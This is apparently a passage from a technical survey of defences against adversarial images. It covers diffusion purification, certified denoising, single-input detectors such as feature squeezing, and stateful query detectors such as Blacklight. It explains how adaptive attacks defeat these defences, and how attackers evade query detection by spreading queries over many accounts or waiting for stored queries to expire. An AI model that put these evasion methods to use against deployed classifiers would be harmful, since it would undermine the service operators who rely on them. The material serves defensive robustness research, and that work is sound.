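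DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, the attack that had broken the simple transformations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers, unlike JPEG, make large, structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA's usual approximation of the purifier gives a poor gradient. A purifier may therefore survive BPDA only because the attack is poorly suited to it.

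Lee and Kim also tested two popular additions, guidance and adversarially trained classifiers. Guidance pulls the rebuilt image towards the input to preserve its content. Under the stronger attack, it lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 24.06%, and to 6.88% with another similarity measure, presumably because it also restores the perturbation. Placing a diffusion purifier in front of one adversarially trained classifier lowered its score from 69.03% to 58.24%, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure makes such a classifier more robust.

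Most tests counted success by purifying the finished adversarial image once and checking the label. But DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker who fails can submit the same image again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single draw understates this risk. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of the purified copies of an image wrong. One submission succeeds with probability 10%, but at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the system instead purifies each submission ten times and takes a majority vote, the attacker needs at least six wrong copies, which happens about once in 7,000 votes.

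*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) tested both rules after correcting errors in earlier attack code. For instance, rounding had caused some programs to compute gradients at slightly different time steps from those the defence used. The table shows successive results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the larger WideResNet-70-16. The third row comes from *ADBM* (2024), which introduced a rival purifier and first re-tested DiffPure.

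| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened process | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, improved attack | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote over ten copies | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one wrong copy in ten is enough | 17.19% |

The last row is 54 points below the first, but the two rows measure different things. Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error, so chance may account for some of the broken images. A majority vote is less sensitive to chance. On ImageNet at 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 kept 29.69% accuracy under a vote over eight copies and 12.11% under the first-error rule, compared with the original 44.39%. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

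They also explain why purification fails. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker with an accurate gradient can work out how to steer it. The perturbation does not have to survive the noise intact if it can make the purifier generate features of the wrong class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offers some support, since its maps of purifier behaviour show that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths or redirects the perturbation.

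Kassis and colleagues replaced the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. Their attack makes smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. Noise hides these less well than it hides fine-grained changes. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet for all three classifiers. These figures do not belong in the table above because the changes may exceed 8/255 at individual pixels.

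### How defenders have replied

Lee and Kim proposed a stronger purifier alongside their attack. It purifies each image eight times in a row, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and the final prediction is a vote over ten such runs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.84% to 55.82%, still about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet it reached 42.15%, slightly above the 39.11% of the best adversarially trained model in their comparison. They measured robust accuracy with the shortened process, and an attack using exact gradients might lower these figures.

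Other groups changed the diffusion model or the way they run it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* trains the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as random noise, so it learns to remove them. *NADD* (2026) increases the noise. MimicDiffusion builds the output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test did not compute a meaningful gradient through the guidance. With that gradient included, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when one wrong copy counted as a failure.

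Testing has become stricter since then. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws per step. *TARO* (2026) tests against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which cut the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own method held up far better. TARO's developers ran that test themselves, and after MimicDiffusion their result needs an outside check.

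Researchers are also extending purifiers from small photographs to the web pages that AI agents read. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that on shopping pages all the protection came from the overall noise level. Methods that estimate from each page where to add noise, or how much, did no better.

### Denoising with a guarantee

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a diffusion model in a defence that comes with a proof. It builds on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Carlini and colleagues first remove the noise with a ready-made diffusion model. The system returns

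g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(denoise(x + δ)) = c,

where f is the classifier and δ is noise with standard deviation σ. To match the noise to the diffusion model, they pick the time step at which (1 − α)/α = σ².

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the cloud around it moves equally little, and most noisy copies could have come from either image. The vote can therefore change only by a limited amount, whatever the classifier and denoiser do. If the winning class has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

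R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates a lower bound from a large sample, and the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the vote is too close, the system abstains, and an operator could treat the input as flagged.

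Carlini and colleagues ran certification on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the share of images that the system classified correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

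More noise extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. The zeros arise because a finite sample cannot prove that p is 1. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8 for the first row. On CIFAR-10, the same approach certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5, and 65.5% after the classifier was trained further on denoised images.

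The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best, but the radius is small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52, three times the certified radius. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 under ℓ∞ allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1. The guarantee therefore does not cover the attacks in the DiffPure tests. Kassis and colleagues left certified versions out of their study.

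Unlike DiffPure, the certified method denoises each copy in one step. Carlini and colleagues found that this gave higher accuracy than the full random reverse process, which produces sharper images but tends to add false details, sometimes from another class. A newer sampler that takes several steps without adding fresh noise did better still, raising a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%.

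Denoising in one step also saves computing time, but processing so many copies is still slow. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, denoising and classifying took 1.5 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, 10,000 copies take just over four hours. The smaller CIFAR-10 models handled 825 images a second, so the 100,000 copies used for each certificate took about two minutes. For methods that run the full reverse process, *DiffSmooth* (2023) saves time by replacing some of the repeated purifications with extra classifier predictions, which are much faster. DiffPure needs far fewer runs, but Nie and colleagues still considered it too slow for real-time use.

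## Detecting an adversarial example from a single input

A detector decides whether to flag an image without changing it, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the original. That seems easier than purification, and around 2017 many researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing. The simplest detectors score each input without comparing it with earlier ones.

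### Three kinds of detector

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) divides detectors into those that check whether predictions agree, those that rely on statistics, and those that consist of a second classifier. Each kind is based on a different assumption about how adversarial examples differ from benign inputs.

A consistency check compares the model's predictions on the input and on a transformed copy. It assumes that slight rounding or smoothing will not change the prediction on a benign image but will remove the effect of an adversarial perturbation. Feinman and co-workers proposed a version that changes the model instead of the image. It repeats the prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time (dropout), and flags the image if the predictions vary too much.

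A statistical detector measures how unusual an input is compared with benign data. It can work on pixels, but most versions use the network's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute from the image. The assumption is that adversarial examples produce activations that benign images rarely produce.

Kernel density estimation, also from Feinman and co-workers, measures how closely training images surround the input. Let h(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer, and suppose the model assigns x to class t. The density is

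KDE(x) = average of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²) over all training images s of class t,

where σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The detector flags x if the density is too low.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) applied local intrinsic dimensionality to adversarial examples. This measure describes how fast the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance. If doubling the distance takes in four times as many benign images, the local dimension is 2, since 2² = 4; if it takes in 32 times as many, the dimension is 5. An image that a perturbation has pushed off the data manifold should have a higher local dimension. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the measure was ineffective when the attacker had prepared the images on a different network,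 so it can miss attacks that make no effort to evade it.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average activation for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much benign activations vary around their class averages. Deviations count for more in directions where benign images vary little. If the activations are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance where the standard deviation is 1, and 16 where it is 0.5. The method assumes that each class's activations are Gaussian, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. The detector computes a distance at every layer and combines the distances by logistic regression. Fitting that regression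 requires labelled examples of attacks, so the method is partly a trained detector.

A fully trained detector is a second classifier that learns from benign and adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues trained one on the images themselves, and Metzen and colleagues trained one on the outputs of the model's inner layers. Grosse and colleagues instead retrained the original model with an extra class for adversarial inputs. All three designs rely on future attacks resembling those in the training data. Xu and colleagues warn that such detectors need many adversarial examples and easily overfit to the attacks used in training.

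### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing is a consistency check built from the simple transformations that failed as stand-alone defences. Xu and colleagues call them squeezers. The filter works as follows:

1. The model classifies the original image x and returns a prediction vector g(x), which lists a probability for each class.
2. Each squeezer makes a simplified copy of the image, and the model classifies that copy too.
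3. For each copy, the filter adds up the absolute differences between the two prediction vectors: score = ‖g(x) − g(squeezed x)‖₁.
4. The filter keeps the largest of these scores.
5. If the largest score is above the threshold, the filter flags the image.

Taking the maximum makes sense because different squeezers undo different attacks. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter removes large changes to a few. However, the maximum also picks out whichever squeezer did the most damage to a benign image, which can raise the false positive rate. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of benign images exceeded, so setting up the filter requires no adversarial examples.

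Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and ships, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the model classifies it as a dog:

| Version of the image | Cat | Dog | Ship | ℓ1 distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| Rounded to 5 bits | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Median filter | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Non-local smoothing | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

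For the median filter, the distance is 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50, the largest of the three. This exceeds 1.2128, the threshold Xu and colleagues used for ImageNet, so the detector flags the image. If squeezing changes the prediction for a benign image of a cat from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), the score is only 0.30 and the image passes.

The score ranges from 0 to 2 and equals twice the probability that moves from some classes to others. With a threshold of 1.2128, the filter flags an input only if squeezing moves more than about 61% of the probability. An attack that leaves the model less certain can stay below that threshold. For example, if squeezing changes the prediction from (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) to (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), it restores the correct label. But the score is 1.10, so the filter accepts the original, incorrect answer, "dog".

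Xu and colleagues tested the filter on MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, using nine static attacks on 100 images each. They set the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The best combination used the three squeezers in the table, with a 2 × 2 median filter. It flagged 85.94% of the adversarial examples that fooled the model, 25.00% of those that failed to fool it, and 8.33% of benign images, above the 5% target. The attacks failed on fewer than 30 of the 900 images, and about half of those were in the test set, so the 25.00% is based on about a dozen images. Flagging a failed attempt is still useful because it can warn the operator early.

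The 85.94% detection rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the nine were versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for very small changes, and the filter flagged between 91.5% and 100% of their successful examples. It flagged only 43.4% of those from the one-step gradient attack, which is one of the oldest attacks and takes among the least computation, and 64.4% of those from its repeated version. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two evade squeezing because they make larger perturbations. But in this test, the one-step attack changed each colour value by only about 2 steps out of 255, half the usual limit for ImageNet.

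On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 84.53% of successful adversarial examples and 4.93% of benign images. When Xu and colleagues raised the threshold until it flagged only 1.28% of benign images, detection fell to 61.88%. MagNet's detectors flagged 50.46% at the same false positive rate. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, MagNet detected 95.61% and feature squeezing 78.75%, both at a false positive rate of 0.40%.

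The quality of the classifier also affects detection. In a companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same researchers tested a median filter with a CIFAR-10 model that classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly. The detector caught 95.27% of adversarial images but also flagged 20.27% of clean ones. They attribute these false positives to the weak model, whose predictions on clean images were already unstable.

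An attacker who knows the filter needs an image that the model misclassifies in the same way before and after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found such images by optimising against the model with and without the median filter at the same time. Rounding gave them no useful gradient, so they restarted the search from several random points and kept the images whose final detector score stayed below a threshold of 0.3076. On CIFAR-10, with rounding to 3 bits and a 2 × 2 median filter, they succeeded on every image they tried. The adversarial images had an average score of 0.168 and the originals 0.225, where a lower score indicates a more normal image.

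The average ℓ2 change in this attack was 0.601, nearly three times the 0.214 that was enough without a defence. The 0.601 average is slightly above the limit of 0.5 used in many papers on CIFAR-10, although He and colleagues considered even larger changes imperceptible.

Xu and colleagues responded by running the attack on their own MNIST detector, which had a much lower threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as success, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of its range. They imposed that limit by clipping the perturbations, and searching within it from the start might have succeeded more often. Without the limit, randomising the cutoff used for rounding lowered the success rate from 68% to 17%. Optimising against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, though many of the resulting images looked obviously wrong. Xu and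 colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on ImageNet, so their ImageNet figures apply only to static attacks.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered three levels of knowledge:

- a zero-knowledge attacker knows the model but is unaware of the detector, so the attack is static;
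- a perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector and all its parameters;
- a limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works and how the operator trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Even against zero-knowledge attackers, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. Metzen's detector, for example, caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks, but against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of benign images.

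With perfect knowledge, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. For trained detectors, they merged the model and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The score for that class was

(D(x) + 1) × the highest score among the ordinary classes,

where D(x) is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it does not. If the highest ordinary score is 12 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 18 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it scores 6 and loses. The attacker then runs a standard targeted attack on the merged classifier. Any image that lands in the chosen ordinary class has fooled the model and passed the detector.

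The table shows results for four of the detectors. Distortion is the average ℓ2 distance from the original image, first without the detector and then with it.

| Detector | Images | Flagged under static attack | Distortion needed by adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
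| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 → 1.1 |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | most | 2.05 → 3.81 |

The dropout detector held up best. Carlini and Wagner first used the merged classifier again for their adaptive attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had they stopped there, it would have seemed fairly robust. They concluded that the attack had failed because the dropout score varied too widely for the optimiser to balance it against the other terms. They then looked for a perturbation that fooled many copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and this succeeded 98% of the time.

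Limiting the attacker's knowledge gave little protection. To test this, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one version of Grosse's defence on each half, and attacked one version using only the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended model. Against kernel density estimation, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

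Carlini and Wagner concluded that randomness was the most promising approach because it made an attack on a known network nearly as hard as a transfer attack. Detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective, which is unsurprising since an attacker can fool the first network too. Detectors that worked on raw pixels failed against strong attacks.

Carlini and Wagner also found that results on MNIST often do not carry over to other images. One detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary in the data. Adversarial digits made much more use of the patterns that vary least, because the border of a normal MNIST picture is almost always black and the attack had slightly brightened some of those pixels. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. On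 CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images with this method.

They advised developers to test with strong attacks, try to defeat their own detector, use more than one set of images and publish the code. They also asked developers to report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. An accuracy figure alone can hide many false alarms.

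### Small perturbations and visible patches

Carlini and Wagner also found that kernel density estimation did not work on CIFAR-10 even against a static attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so it looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own. A likely explanation is that the attack pushes the activations towards the middle of the wrong class, because that makes the model confident in the wrong answer. The image is then close to a natural photograph in its pixels and to ordinary members of the wrong class in its activations, so an anomaly detector, which flags whatever looks unlike benign data, has little to detect.

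This kind of detector works better on visible patches. An adversarial patch is a sticker or printed area of limited size that the attacker can fill with any pattern and colours. Suppose a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of an ImageNet picture and changes each colour value there by 30% of the range. The ℓ2 distance from the original picture is then about 26, while a perturbation of 4/255 spread over the whole picture can reach only 6.1. The change is also all in one place, so a detector can compare that region with its surroundings, and an operator can cover it and run the model again.

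Results for feature squeezing are consistent with this. One version of Carlini and Wagner's attack changes only 0.3% to 0.5% of an ImageNet picture's pixels, but changes those pixels by up to about 90% of their possible range. The joint detector flagged at least 98% of the successful examples. The comparison with patches is limited, because a small median filter removes scattered pixels but would leave most of a solid patch in place. Benign photographs also contain posters, logos and stickers, which a patch detector may flag by mistake, and an attacker can choose a pattern that resembles these objects.

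### Combining weak detectors

If each detector catches some attacks that the others miss, a combination might be hard to evade. He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with three independently designed detectors: Gong's network on images, Metzen's network on inner layers, and Feinman's kernel density estimate. The combined system flagged an image if any of the three did. To attack it, they used the same kind of merged classifier, with the highest of the three detector scores as D(x).

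The average ℓ2 distortion rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors. A distortion of 0.18, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each colour value by less than one step out of 255.

The combination added so little because the detectors shared weaknesses. He and colleagues built adversarial examples against one detector at a time and checked how often these also fooled the others:

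| Examples built against | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

More than 90% of the examples built against either of the other two detectors also fooled Feinman's, so adding it to either one gave almost no extra protection. Examples built against Feinman's detector rarely fooled the other two, so combining detectors still gave some protection against those examples. But an attacker can optimise against all three at once instead of relying on examples that transfer from one detector to another.

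An ensemble whose members were designed to work together did little better. Abbasi and Gagné trained specialist classifiers on groups of classes that attacks tend to confuse, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of an adversarial input. Warren He and colleagues made every relevant specialist agree on the wrong digit for all the MNIST images they tried, although this took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier.

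*ATHENA* (2020) argues that the problem is the small number of defences. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. According to the paper, two or three transformations rarely work against every type of attack, but in a large and varied set, some can work where others fail. This is a reasonable defence against an attacker who uses a standard attack without knowing the defence. Against an attacker who optimises over the whole set, adding classifiers helps only if their weaknesses differ, and He's results show that detectors with quite different designs can have much the same weaknesses.

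### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers more often include an adaptive attack, but the attacker's knowledge still varies. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) presents a detector that measures inconsistencies between a network's layers, and tests it under an adaptive attack in combination with each of three adversarially trained classifiers. An image counted as a success if the classifier labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it. By this measure, the most robust classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 55.88% alone to 83.08% with the detector.

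The detector flagged 73.03% of adversarial images in that test. If its flags had been unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the combined figure would have been 55.88% + 0.7303 × 44.12%, or 88.10%. The measured figure was 83.08%, which means the detector caught only about 62% of the images that fooled the classifier. The same calculation gives 76% and 71% for the two less robust classifiers, so in these tests the detector caught a smaller share of the remaining errors when the classifier was more robust.

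One of those classifiers had a robust accuracy of 6.84% by itself and 77.44% when combined with the detector. The detector supplied 70.60 of those percentage points, so the result depends almost entirely on how hard the people running the attack tried to evade it. Outside researchers should repeat the test with their own attacks.

*GeoDetect* (2026) applies local intrinsic dimensionality and distances to nearest neighbours to models that take both images and text. Its adaptive attacker maximises

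attack objective − ζ × detector score,

where ζ sets how much weight evasion gets. In one of the two adaptive tests, the attacker knows the model, the type of detector, its score and its calibration rule, but uses a different batch of clean reference images from the one in the detector. This is less than perfect knowledge, so an attacker who obtained the actual reference images might do better.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested whether a trained detector can recognise attacks it has not seen. They trained their detector on examples from a repeated gradient attack and tested it on four other attacks without retraining. They report that it still separated clean from adversarial images well. This reduces the concern about overfitting, but all five attacks were static, and they ran their adaptive test separately.

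Two other papers aim their attacks at the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trains a detector on deliberately difficult examples and compares it with others by attacking each detector through its own score. This is fairer than testing every detector on the same stored images, which would favour any detector the attack did not target. *GraphRectify* (2026) transfers a detector from one network to another, and its final test uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

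*USAD* (2026) also reports an adaptive attack with full access to the classifier and detector, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But its score compares one set of images with another, so a high value suggests that a batch contains adversarial examples but doesn't identify which images to quarantine. Carlini and Wagner tested an older method of this type and found that it missed the attack even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

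These newer detectors were tested by their own developers. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues compared eight earlier detectors on four image collections and released their test code so that others could add new detectors. There still seems to be no similar independent comparison of the 2025 and 2026 detectors with an adaptive attack on each.

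## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

Even when a single-input detector misses an adversarial example, the series of queries used to find it may be easy to notice. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to spot a query attack in progress.

### Why a search produces near-duplicates

Many online services return only a label, which tells an attacker little about how close an image is to changing class. NES, a common query attack, compensates by sending many queries. It starts from a picture of the class the attacker wants the model to output and gradually moves it towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise. At each step it creates four noisy versions of the current image and queries 50 slightly altered copies of each, 200 queries in total, to measure how often the model still returns the attacker's chosen label. With the default settings, each colour value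 in a copy differs from the noisy version by at most 0.001 of the full range, or about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale.

The boundary attack starts from the same kind of picture but does not estimate a gradient. It follows the line where the label changes, alternating random sideways steps with small steps towards the original. Its queries also closely resemble each other. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks on ImageNet in *Blacklight* and found that the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between random pairs of photographs.

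### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for services that require an account:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns each query into 256 numbers, which the system stores under the user's account for a limited time.
2. For each new query, the system finds the 50 nearest stored encodings and averages their distances.
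3. If the average is below a threshold, the system flags the query and the operator can close the account.
4. The system then clears the account's stored queries.

The encoder is there because pixel distances are easy to inflate. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture makes it only slightly brighter but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to minimise

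‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ encode a picture and a shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copy, and e₃ and e₄ encode two unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes unrelated pictures apart until the distance between them reaches m, which they set to √10.

The detector's threshold was chosen so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 50 of 50,000, if they arrived as queries in random order. Those pictures are nearly all different, so this false positive rate may not hold for users who send similar images.

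The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it can raise at most one flag per 51 queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) also points out this limit. The table shows averages for successful attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, static | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, static | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
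| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with a learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack on a locally trained copy | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the number of flags is almost exactly the number of queries divided by 51, so the detector raised a flag at nearly every opportunity. The last three attacks are adaptive. For the learned disguise, Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder to produce copies that differ widely in their pixels but keep the same label. This attack avoided nearly two thirds of the possible flags, and would have triggered only 12 flags against a detector that used plain pixel distance.

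### What the detector costs an attacker

Every attack in the table can still succeed if the attacker has enough accounts. If an attack needs 10,000 answers and the operator closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 200 accounts. The queries cost $15 at the price Chen and colleagues quote for Google's image service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries. If opening an account costs $5, the detector adds $1,000, but if accounts are free it adds only some inconvenience. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to open in bulk, for example with identity checks.

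*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who opens a new account after each ban. The detector flagged 6 of 328 queries, and the model answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed. A more careful attacker could first find the limit and then stop at 30 queries per account. The 10,000-query attack would then take 334 accounts and might never be flagged.

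An attacker with a single account can wait for old queries to expire. If the operator keeps them for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise trigger 97 flags takes 9,700 hours, or about 13 months. If the operator keeps each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the incriminating ones by sending unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 970,000 queries and $1,500, compared with $20 for an attack on the undefended service. Storage costs the operator much less, since a user who sent the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 GB.

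A rate limit slows an attack without examining the queries. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or a week, at one query a minute. This assumes the attacker has one account and can't reduce the number of queries. With 200 accounts in parallel, the same attack takes 50 minutes. NES is well suited to being split across accounts because the 200 queries within a step don't depend on each other's answers.

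OWASP also estimates that adversarial patches typically need only tens of queries, so the same limit would delay such an attack by about an hour. A cap on total traffic would stop attackers from speeding up by adding accounts, but it would also slow down everyone else. Some systems, such as emergency dispatch or real-time fraud detection, may not tolerate any such limit.

### Comparing fingerprints across all accounts

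Blacklight ignores accounts and compares each query with everything the service has recently received. Pooling all users' queries in Chen's detector would be too slow. With a million small images in store, Li and colleagues found that it delayed each query by about 240 times the model's normal running time. Blacklight replaces the nearest-neighbour search with a lookup:

1. It rounds every colour value coarsely, by default in steps of 50, which removes most small changes.
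2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one position at a time. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture give 3,053 windows.
3. It adds a secret value to each window and computes a hash, a number that changes unpredictably if anything in the window changes and that nobody can feasibly reverse.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
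5. It flags the query if the fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker changes one colour value enough to alter its rounded value, the change affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows and replaces, on average, about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. If two unrelated pictures had a tenth of their hashes in common, their fingerprints would share at most about five of their 50 hashes. Li and colleagues used this kind of calculation to derive the probability of a flag, and concluded that false positives should be very rare as long as benign pictures differ much more than attack queries do.

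Lookup time barely grows with the number of stored queries, whereas comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes. A fingerprint takes up 1.6 kB if each of its hashes is 32 bytes. The store would therefore grow by 480 GB a day at 300 million images a day, the volume Li and colleagues cite for Facebook's content moderation. They suggest clearing it every day or two.

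In the 2022 tests, Blacklight detected seven of eight attacks after two to nine queries, and the eighth, the boundary attack, after fewer than 50 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary attack. When the system refused to answer flagged queries, none of the eight attacks succeeded.

If an attacker can open another account, the share of queries that a detector flags matters more than how soon it flags the first one. To get 10,000 answers from a detector that blocks 1.8% of queries, as in the account-switching example, an attacker has to send about 10,200. If the detector blocks 90%, the attacker has to send 100,000. The real number is probably higher still, because an attack also makes less progress when the attacker can't choose which queries get answered.

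### Near-duplicates from honest users

Security cameras, burst photographs and video frames also produce long runs of similar images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight and a new detector of their own on sequences of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each kind. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences each detector flagged.

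| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Different photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its default settings, Blacklight flagged camera stills almost as reliably as attacks. Tuning removed the false alarms, but the detector then missed more than half of the attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) treats this trade-off as fundamental to similarity-based detectors and derives upper limits on their detection rates. Blacklight may still work well where users rarely send similar pictures, but operators who run it on camera feeds should expect many false alarms.

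### Attackers who learn the threshold

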